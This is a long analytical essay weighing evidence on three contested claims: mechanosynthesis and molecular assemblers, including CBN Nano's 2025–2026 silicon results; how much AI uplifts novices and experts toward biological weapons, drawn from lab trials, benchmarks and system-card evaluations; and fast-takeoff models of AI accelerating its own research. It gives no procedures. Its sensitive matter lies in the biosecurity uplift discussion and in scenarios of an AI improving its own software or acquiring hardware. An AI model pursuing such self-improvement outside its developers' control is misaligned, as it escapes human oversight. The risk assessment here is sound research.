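In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering held a workshop shortly before the letters appeared. According to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many participants thought that self-replicating nanorobots were likely to be physically impossible. The full study, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), was mostly about other topics, such as the health effects of nanoparticles. GiveWell found related ideas on only two of its pages, 28 and 109. There the committee reported that it knew of no evidence in peer-reviewed journals that anyone could make such machines, and no sign that mainstream researchers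 or companies wanted to try. It cited the letters, one paper by Chris Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. Because the committee consulted so few sources, its failure to find evidence for such machines adds hardly anything to the case that they are impossible.

Congress requested the American review. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) explains that the committee had to determine the technical feasibility of "molecular self-assembly" for manufacturing. That phrase normally refers to molecules that arrange themselves, which nobody disputed. After a workshop in February 2005, the committee split the task in two and discussed Drexler's kind of manufacturing separately, in four pages. It said his questions fell outside both conventional science, which seeks new knowledge, and conventional engineering, which designs things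 that can be built more or less immediately.

The committee found no specific error in his calculations but also no way to rely on them, so it left the feasibility claim open and recommended experiments. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* quotes the committee's request for demonstrations that would supply "ground truth for abstract models". The committee's review is the more useful of the two because it identifies the kind of evidence that would change the committee's mind.

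### The attempt on diamond

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle were already leading an effort to provide such evidence. Their Nanofactory Collaboration, founded in the early 2000s, planned to build working prototypes of mechanosynthesis on diamond, then assemble complex structures under programmed control, then run the process in parallel on a huge scale, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. It expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 but missed that date.

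As far as titotal could tell when writing *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, every publication on the collaboration's list was theoretical or computational. One paper simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, which is an example of the sticky fingers problem. titotal compares it to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the foundation, and then ripping your hand away, when the brick may well come with it. In the simulation, a tool with germanium atoms at the joint failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. A later paper reported a more advanced simulation in which the germanium tool always succeeded, which titotal found hard to believe. The paper also found that two tools would fuse or otherwise ruin each other if they touched.

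Moriarty led the only experimental team that joined the project. He came to it through a 2004 debate in which he called the proposed carbon-placing reaction "practically near-impossible" but approved of trying it. The work began in 2008, and after ten months the team had a few poorly resolved images of the diamond surface. The main problem was the microscope's tip. On silicon, a damaged tip is fairly easy to restore, for instance by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so each repair meant moving the tip to a metal sample and back. The team gave up on diamond and switched to silicon, where it used a tip to operate a mechanical switch.

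The Nottingham result is evidence of how hard the work was in practice at one laboratory with 2008 instruments. The team never got as far as testing the carbon-placing reaction, so it learned nothing about whether the reaction works.

In 2023 titotal looked at this record and judged the research "fairly dead". Placing a single pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard, and a builder would then have to keep placing more pairs, prevent the tools from jamming, and find supplies of material and energy. titotal therefore guessed that the work would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research. Moriarty, whom titotal consulted, added that scanning probes had not yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Researchers had been sliding atoms across surfaces since IBM spelled out its name in xenon, but routinely picking an atom up and dropping it again was much harder.

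### Results on silicon, 2025 and 2026

The programme had continued inside a company. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the Canadian Bank Note Company acquired a firm called Nanofactory Corporation in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote CBN Nano's three main experimental papers, and the Canadian government paid for part of the work.

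A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface, mapping it with a tiny electric current. Experimenters seldom know which atoms are at the end of the tip, so they can't rely on it as a chemical tool. CBN reversed the arrangement by using identical, specially designed molecules on a surface as the tips and putting the workpiece, a flat piece of silicon, on the moving probe. Each molecule can both image the workpiece and react with it. Electric pulses still help prepare the tools, and in the carbon experiments they also prepared the sites. During the reaction itself, the voltage is zero, and only the mechanical approach and retreat make and break the bonds.

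*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) reports removing single chosen hydrogen atoms, the reaction that Moriarty had listed twenty years earlier as not yet done. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports placing two-carbon units on hydrogen-covered silicon and then adding more carbon to them. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports placing carbon on bare silicon and removing silicon atoms from it.

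| Operation | Successes | 95% interval | Temperature | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a chosen hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 (96%) | 82–99% | cryogenic | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a two-carbon unit at a prepared site | 184 of 197 (93%) | 89–96% | 4 K | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second unit beside it | 71 of 73 (97%) | 91–99% | 4 K | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one of the two to four carbons | 45 of 49 (92%) | 81–97% | 4 K | Cowie and colleagues |
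| Extend the other to four carbons | 27 of 32 (84%) | 68–93% | 4 K | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a two-carbon unit on bare silicon | 107 of 197 (54%) | 47–61% | 4 K | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 63 of 63 (100%) | 94–100% | 4 K | Blue and colleagues |
| The same | 100 of 100 (100%) | 96–100% | 77 K | Blue and colleagues |

The papers give the intervals for placing carbon, and the same formula (Wilson's) gives the others. Cowie and colleagues also arranged nine units, 18 carbon atoms in all, in the shape of an X. The units stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 K, four degrees above absolute zero.

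The lower success rate for the last carbon step may be partly chance, since it rests on 32 attempts and its uncertainty interval overlaps those of the easier steps. But a physical cause is also plausible, because one wrong product kept appearing at that step and at no other. Both explanations that Cowie and colleagues propose involve the four-carbon chain already next to the target. If either is right, crowding could become a more serious problem as structures grow.

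The researchers identify these products indirectly, from microscope images, changes in the tool, and agreement with simulations. The evidence is strong for the two-carbon unit, because the company's researchers had also produced the same structure by another method. It is somewhat weaker for the four-carbon chain, which nobody had reported before. The simulated image of the chain contains a detail that the microscope image lacks, which Cowie and colleagues attribute to limited resolution.

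### What the silicon results settle

Positioned covalent chemistry works in at least one system. In a vacuum, without enzymes or liquid, a tool can carry a fragment to a chosen site, bond it there and release it. Smalley's last letter said this could not be done reliably, and he was wrong about these reactions. Biostasis concludes that in these limited systems, the fat fingers and sticky fingers problems have turned out to be "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions".

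In the release step, the tool retreats and either its bond to the carbon breaks, leaving the carbon in place, or another bond breaks instead. In calculations by Cowie and colleagues on stand-in molecules, the bond that has to break was very slightly stronger than the bond between carbon and silicon. Those figures alone suggested that success and failure were about equally likely, but in practice the right bond broke more than nine times in ten. Simulations of the diamond tool had also given conflicting results for the same kind of step, so arguments for or against assemblers that rest on such calculations should be treated as highly uncertain.

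Smalley was partly right, since his remark that mere pushing gives too little control describes the results on bare silicon fairly well. On that surface, the same tool placed its carbon only 54% of the time, and the researchers could rarely aim for structures that needed more than about five operations in a row. Drexler's advice to choose different conditions worked, but the rate reached 93% only when the researchers covered the silicon with hydrogen and opened two reactive spots for each unit. Some of the extra control came from the prepared site, and some from a designed molecule that holds the fragment upright, although that molecule is far simpler than an enzyme.

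Blue and colleagues also showed that redesigning the tool can change the reaction. They replaced the germanium atom at its core with carbon, expecting the stronger bond to hold, and the new tool pulled out silicon every time. They attribute the change to that one atom, but they also shortened the molecule's legs, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

Smalley's claim about the list has not been refuted so far. The papers report four reactions, all on one crystal surface: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, placing a two-carbon unit on silicon, and bonding another such unit to the first. These fall well short of a chemistry for building gears and conveyors, and nobody yet knows how quickly the list will grow. Moriarty's prediction of success with a narrow and judicious choice of materials fits the results better than either man's letters do. His preference for scanning probes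 also fits them better. GiveWell recorded that he was more enthusiastic about these probes, while Drexler and Jones expected more from soft, biological materials.

Errors are also an obstacle. If the four carbon steps in the table are independent, the whole eight-carbon pattern succeeds about 70% of the time. A hundred such steps, at 93% each, would all succeed about once in a thousand tries. A builder can inspect the work after every step, and repair is possible in simple cases. Blue and colleagues once removed a stray silicon atom left by an earlier operation. Even so, the error rate is still many powers of ten higher than that of the digital switches Drexler uses as a comparison.

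Assembling objects quickly would require many devices working in parallel. Nobody has attempted this, and CBN works with one molecule at a time. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so one device placing two atoms at a time, a million times a second, would need about 800 billion years to assemble it. *Nanosystems* gives a figure of under 10,000 seconds, which would require about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ such devices working at once.

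Each molecule also works only once. After it gives up its carbon, the researchers move on to a fresh one. A factory would need to reload its tools, and the published experiments don't do this. They also bring self-copying no closer, because the apparatus makes none of its own parts. The molecules come from ordinary chemical synthesis, and the silicon probes are made with chip-making methods.

The experiments have also not yet produced a three-dimensional structure. Adding carbon to carbon starts to build away from the flat surface, but the longest chain has four atoms. Raising the temperature may prove easier, since silicon removal worked as well at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, as it did at 4 K. Going from there to room temperature would roughly double the thermal jiggling, which grows with the square root of the temperature. Unwanted rearrangements are more worrying because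 their rate rises much faster with temperature. On bare silicon, the gap left by a single missing atom kept switching between arrangements even at 4 K.

### Checks from outside, and the pace since 2023

All of this evidence comes from one company. The June 2026 paper declares a financial interest and patents, and describes the underlying data as company property, available to academics on reasonable request. *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM* (Thanabalasingam, 2026), presented at a conference in Ottawa that month, listed the hydrogen paper as submitted for peer review. As of December 2026, no outside laboratory appears to have reported reproducing any of the results. The repeated trials and published failure counts make a simple mistake about the main effect unlikely, but another group's success would show how much the results depend on CBN's own molecules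 and equipment.

Most of the published reaction comes from sympathisers. Future Timeline (2026) calls the carbon work a substantial advance on methods in which molecules landed and reacted at random. Somewhereville, the website of a CBN scientist, says the 2026 results resolve a question of feasibility. That claim is fair for the question Smalley raised about mechanically guided reactions, but much too strong for the question of whether anyone can build a nanofactory. Biostasis, which hopes that nanotechnology will one day repair people preserved by cryonics, nevertheless distinguishes the two questions and lists independent replication among what is still to come.

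titotal's estimate of 60 years or more now needs some revision. Part of the reasoning was that placing one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard, and within three years a company had done it hundreds of times, though on silicon. The estimate also assumed the visible rate of research in 2023, and that rate was misleading. titotal could find barely any mention of the subject after 2013, yet the company was at work for much of that time. A more than forty-strong list of authors on the carbon paper suggests an effort of a different size from the one at Nottingham. The work was not entirely hidden, since Freitas, Merkle and colleagues obtained a patent on mechanosynthesis in 2023, but a careful reader of the journals missed it. Close observers can count on the early warning that GiveWell's interviewees expected only if they follow patents and companies as well as journals.

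It is hard to say how much shorter the estimate should be. Measured against the collaboration's plan, CBN has completed something like the first stage in an easier material and started the second. titotal never divided the 60 years among the stages, but presumably assigned most of them to the later stages, about which the new results provide little evidence. They provide even less about the free-living machines in Yudkowsky's scenario, which would have to work without the vacuum, the low temperatures and the microscope.

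AI is the other reason to expect a different pace. In 2023 titotal's own gains from AI were help with coding and funding applications, but that description is now badly out of date. Moriarty had suggested that machine learning could take over slow jobs such as improving a microscope's tip and positioning single molecules. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that manipulates individual molecules to build materials with atomic precision. This kind of automation could speed up the long series of careful single operations that CBN's method requires. It would do less to shorten the delays that titotal expected to set the pace, such as ordering parts, preparing samples and working out why the last experiment failed.

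## Biological weapons: the dispute over how easy AI makes them

Biological weapons are known to be possible, since dangerous pathogens occur in nature and the United States and the Soviet Union both ran weapons programmes. The dispute about AI is therefore over practical feasibility, meaning how hard such a weapon is to produce and how much AI changes that. Research results can raise or lower estimates of the difficulty, but they could not rule the weapons out in the way Smalley hoped to rule out assemblers.

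How much easier AI makes biological weapons depends heavily on who is trying to make them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report published with the model in September, defines two versions of the claim that AI could help. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use known weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. CB-1 concerns how many people could do harm, while CB-2 concerns how much harm an already capable group could do. Most of the public argument is about novices, but the US National Academies' 2025 report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, dealt mainly with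 specialised design software for trained scientists, so it bears more on the CB-2 version.

### Four claims inside one sentence

"AI makes biological weapons easy to produce" combines at least four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- AI gives correct information about difficult biological work.
- Lack of information is what stops people.
- Help on a screen improves what people can do at a laboratory bench.
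- Somebody who succeeds at a laboratory task could go on to produce a usable weapon.

For a novice who relies on AI, all four claims have to hold to some degree. A high score on a written test supports the claim that the information is correct, but is weak evidence for the rest. A laboratory trial tests whether the AI's help extends to practical laboratory work, but it provides almost no evidence about the step from a laboratory task to a weapon.

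### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to write down or teach. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, has done the most to bring it into the debate. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she examined past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and concluded that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success. Her 2014 book develops the argument, and a reader's summary, *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, recommends it as a corrective to the belief that such weapons are trivially easy and cheap to make. If governments with money, staff and documents struggled, a chatbot that supplies more documents should not make much difference.

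As Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge*, laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship, so it is largely missing from the text on which developers train AI. George Mason University (2024) summarises Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that AI does not remove the barrier, because new tools create problems that people need new kinds of expertise to solve. Since the 1980s, commentators have expected one new biotechnology after another to put biological weapons within reach of untrained people, which is a reason for caution about the latest prediction.

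The historical evidence shows that documents and money were not enough, but nobody in those programmes had an adviser that could answer follow-up questions at any hour and suggest why an experiment had failed. That is part of what a mentor does, and the old cases can't settle whether AI can do enough of it.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, object instead in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks but take years to learn how to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, but argue that a dangerous outcome may not require all of that judgment.

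The disagreement is largely about which skills the harmful task needs. This question is awkward to debate in public because, as Nielsen said of catastrophe scenarios in general, a fully detailed answer would itself be dangerous. Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. If a lack of hands-on skill is the main barrier, AI should help people a great deal with written work and much less with lab work.

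### Results on a screen

The first controlled studies date from early 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the research organisation RAND compared attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI, and found no significant difference. OpenAI ran a similar comparison with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to AI raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* takes the RAND exercises as a sign that the risks "might not be transformative" but that AI could still make tacit knowledge less of a barrier. The RAND and OpenAI results are now dated, since both studies tested models far weaker than today's.

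Scores on written tests have since risen substantially. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting, 172 of which require images, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. Expert virologists scored 22.1% on average, while Anthropic reports 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test measures knowledge relevant to the risk but not the ability to carry out misuse from beginning to end.

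The models' lead over the experts is large enough to take seriously, but differences of a few points between models are not. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. A model with a strong average can also be weak at some kinds of task. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), models were better at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence than at tasks that called for tacit knowledge or a sense of what an expert would consider the best approach.

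A model's own score does not show how much it helps a person. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured this help by giving novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with or without AI. The headline result, that AI made them 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which slightly exaggerates the change. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. That is a big effect, although the novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong. On the one test that required long written answers, the group without AI scored 0.582 and the group with AI scored 0.534, a difference small enough to be chance.

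### The laboratory trial

Until 2026, there was little evidence on whether such gains carried over to physical laboratory work. The few earlier trials were short or had ten or fewer participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran between June and August 2025.

The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that were meant to collectively simulate a demanding piece of virology. The staff who judged the results did not know who had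 used AI. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as their main measure of success.

Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) managed it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the result. Almost all 77 expected a different one.

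| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The detailed results favour AI somewhat more than the headline result does. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. On one of them, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also broke the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

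### What the null result can exclude

When a trial fails to find a difference, how much it rules out depends on its size and on how often people succeed. Only nine of the 153 people in this trial succeeded. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI having cut novices' chances of success to about a quarter or having more than doubled them.

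The results don't fit the large effects people had predicted. Four successes in 77 give a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 13% (by Wilson's formula, as for the silicon experiments), well below the median forecast of 27% and the 40% the researchers had planned for. Anyone who believed in the summer of 2025 that a chatbot could turn a large share of beginners into competent virologists within two months should have abandoned that view.

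The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only 36% of the time. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and detecting that change 90% of the time would take more than 400 people in each group. An effect of this size matters a great deal for a threat model, because nearly twice as many novices would succeed.

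The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is less reliable than the registered one, but it supports their conclusion that the benefit was modest, at least for the participants and models tested.

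### Why the test and the trial point different ways

Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. The people in the trial also used the models less fully than a test does. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although many questions in the Virology Capabilities Test depend on one. But heavier users were no more likely to succeed at the one task where the researchers could check. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to learn by watching.

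Better information also makes less difference to the outcome of a long task, because other steps can still fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs a sound plan and then competent bench work, and that AI raises the chance of a sound plan from 50% to 90%. If only one person in ten can do the bench work, overall success rises from 5% to 9%. A written test of planning would show a large gain, but a trial of the whole project with 75 people in each group would probably miss the four-point increase.

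The trial's records support the natural explanation, that novices lacked hands-on skill, less well than its headline result does. Experts had expected one of the tasks to be hard because it relies on skills that people normally learn from a mentor. More than half of the novices completed it with the internet alone, which supports the position of Jia and her colleagues.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for a task that began with planning on a computer and ended with work at the bench. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who got that far counted as having passed the planning stage, and only 12 finished the task, so the bench work looked like the bottleneck. The notebooks showed that only 29 of them had used a workable approach in their last attempt.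 Measured against those 29, the success rate at the bench was 41%, about double what the original analysis suggested. The models had often given bad advice, including mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues say 2026 models no longer make.

If they are right, the trial partly measured how good the information was in mid-2025, and newer models could do better in a repeat. The 41% is an upper estimate, though, because the 29 were probably more skilled or more careful than the others, who might have failed in the lab even with a good plan. Even among the 29, 17 failed. SecureBio, which did the analysis with RAND, also published the essay against the tacit-knowledge barrier, so its staff had a view to defend. The dispute will remain unresolved until somebody repeats the trial with current models.

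### Government and company evaluations

Britain's AI Security Institute reached a more worrying conclusion than Hong and colleagues. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute reported in December 2025 that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write feasible plans for a difficult virology task with AI than with the internet alone. It also found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI, meaning tasks that involve handling real biological material. The finding about plans agrees with the on-screen studies. The wet lab finding doesn't contradict the American trial, in which four novices succeeded with AI and five succeeded without it. Showing that novices can succeed with AI doesn't measure uplift unless they are compared with a group working without it.

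Anthropic's 2026 evaluations rely largely on expert judgment. For Claude Mythos 5.1, specialists worked through harmful scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any model a 4, which is reserved for insight matching that of a world leader in the field. The model made errors of scale and presented guesses as if they were established figures. Users who knew how to challenge it tended to catch these errors, while others carried them forward. Hong and colleagues suspected that their novices had the same trouble catching errors, using models more than a year older.

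In the summary, the company judges that the model has the CB-1 threshold capabilities. In the detailed section, however, it writes that it is difficult to be fully confident, and that it "conservatively" treats the model as having them and applies the corresponding safeguards. The summary's judgment is therefore a precaution, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a finding that AI now enables novices to make weapons.

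Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, agrees, but objects that the judgment rests on subjective grading by perhaps fewer than ten experts and that no third party checked it. The margin has also narrowed. In June, Anthropic had called the same decision about Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The published laboratory trials have tested novices, so there is little laboratory evidence about the trained people Anthropic was describing.

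AI does help trained people write better plans. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports a trial in which participants wrote virology plans. Plans written with the internet alone averaged 11.6 critical failures, compared with 6.5 for those written with an earlier model and 4.3 with the new one. That is a large drop, but if one critical failure is enough to make a project fail, a plan with four would still fail.

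The newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, shows a similar pattern. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its account of an exercise that gave teams 16 hours to work on one of two research problems. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No team has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Such opinions are weaker evidence than they seem, because in the 2025 trial people without AI grew more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while people who had it grew less convinced that it did. Mowshowitz accepts the company's conclusion on CB-2 but asks what score would have changed it, and doubts that this method will catch a decisive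 advance before it happens.

### From a laboratory task to an epidemic

None of these studies measures, or could measure, the probability of an attack. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, and they warn against concluding that their participants could have completed a whole project unaided. A real attack also needs someone who wants to carry it out. The only figures for the overall risk are forecasts.

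*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a July 2025 survey, asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several capabilities, one of which was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most respondents did not expect AI to match such a team before 2030, but models had already done so. The 1.5% figure also depended on the other capabilities, and people who learn that AI reached a milestone early may decide that it meant less than they had thought, so this result does not show that the experts' real estimate was 1.5%.

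The respondents in the companion survey to the laboratory trial did get to revise their answers. Parry and colleagues asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. The median was 0.3% before the results and 0.2% after. Of the 65 people who answered twice, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Answers varied widely in the first round, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%, but this range narrowed considerably after people saw the results and one another's forecasts.

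One hypothetical question in that survey bears on the gap between completing a laboratory task and making a weapon. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median forecast of an outbreak would be 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would only about double the forecast risk. One reason may be that "human-caused" outbreaks include laboratory accidents, which help for novices would hardly affect. The respondents did not expect such a result soon, predicting that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Their record suggests these forecasts could be too high or too low, since they overestimated the results of the 2025 trial, but scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

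*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models how AI assistance would change the risk of an epidemic, using historical cases and expert estimates. It assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who could do the laboratory work by ten percentage points and also enables them to plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the added deaths by the increase in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the estimate depends as much on the assumed severity as on anything a laboratory trial could measure. The 2025 trial found no ten-point rise, and its interval for the difference between the groups runs from about ten points worse with AI to seven points better.

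## Fast takeoff: the mechanisms and the evidence

Nobody can run a trial of a fast takeoff the way researchers can give novices a laboratory and count how many succeed. So people judge whether one could happen from a chain of reasoning, models of past progress and, since 2025, measurements of how much AI already speeds up the companies that build it.

### From Good's argument to a growth rate

The reasoning dates from 1965, when I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, published a paper on "ultraintelligent" machines, which would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and remarks that many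 people have since questioned that certainty.

Good's premises don't determine how fast machines would improve. A machine that took thirty years to design a slightly better successor would satisfy all of them. Yudkowsky therefore asked how much an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself, and illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as how much each round adds.

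Yudkowsky says he is not arguing from the analogy, but the analogy helps separate three scenarios he describes. In the "fizzle", each gain needs so much more computing power than the last that self-improvement soon stalls. In the "combustion", AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth speeds up gradually. In the "explosion", an AI improves its own software, or acquires more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories. The explosion scenario eventually reaches molecular nanotechnology, so it includes the assembler claim.

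In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated online whether an AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly. Yudkowsky later attributed roughly the combustion view to Hanson. Even that view implies fast change by ordinary standards, since Hanson had predicted a world economy that doubles in a month to a year.

Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gave the argument its current form in 2025. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the broadest claim, that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, confine themselves to AI software, meaning algorithms, training data and everything else that improves AI apart from additional computing power. Their loop runs as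 follows:

1. AI becomes able to do all the work of an AI company's researchers.
2. The company runs many copies on the chips it already owns. Davidson and Houlden picture 30 AI systems in place of each researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast.
3. The copies find better software, so the same chips do more.
4. Better software means more or better AI researchers, who find further improvements.
5. Improvements also get harder to find. If the growing workforce outpaces the growing difficulty, each improvement arrives sooner than the last.

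### The threshold

Everything in the fifth step depends on a quantity called *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the model of Davidson and Houlden, the time software takes to double changes after each doubling by the factor

2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

where *p* measures how well research effort adds up when more of it happens at once. If twice the researchers got twice as much done in a month, *p* would be 1. It is lower if they duplicate each other's work or wait for computers. When *r* is above 1 the exponent is negative, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. When *r* is below 1, each takes longer.

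Davidson and Houlden estimate that software efficiency has recently doubled about every seven months. Their median guess is that full automation would immediately make software progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling would take roughly one month. Ten doublings would improve software about a thousandfold, which they count as three years of recent AI progress from software and chips together.

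| *r* | First five doublings, in months (*p* = 1) | Time for ten doublings (*p* = 1) | Time for ten doublings (*p* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 85 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1, 0.89, 0.79, 0.71, 0.63 | 6.3 months | 8.6 months |
| 2 | 1, 0.71, 0.50, 0.35, 0.25 | 3.3 months | 6.5 months |

With *r* at 2 and *p* at 1, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than three and a half months. No real process does that, so Davidson and Houlden lower *r* as software approaches a ceiling, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point. They admit this range involves a fair amount of guesswork.

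The last column shows that the threshold matters less in the first year than the argument about it suggests. If parallel work is inefficient, three of the four rows reach three years of progress within a year, including the one where *r* is exactly 1. Most of that progress comes from the initial jump. An evaluator therefore can't infer a fast takeoff from *r* being above 1, or a slow one from *r* being slightly below 1.

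Davidson and Houlden put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and give progress about a 60% chance of accelerating after the initial jump. The 60% follows almost entirely from the range they chose. They spread their credence evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of it above 1. If the range started at 0.2, the share would be 44%. Evidence on past software progress informs the range, but it comes from a period when humans did the research.

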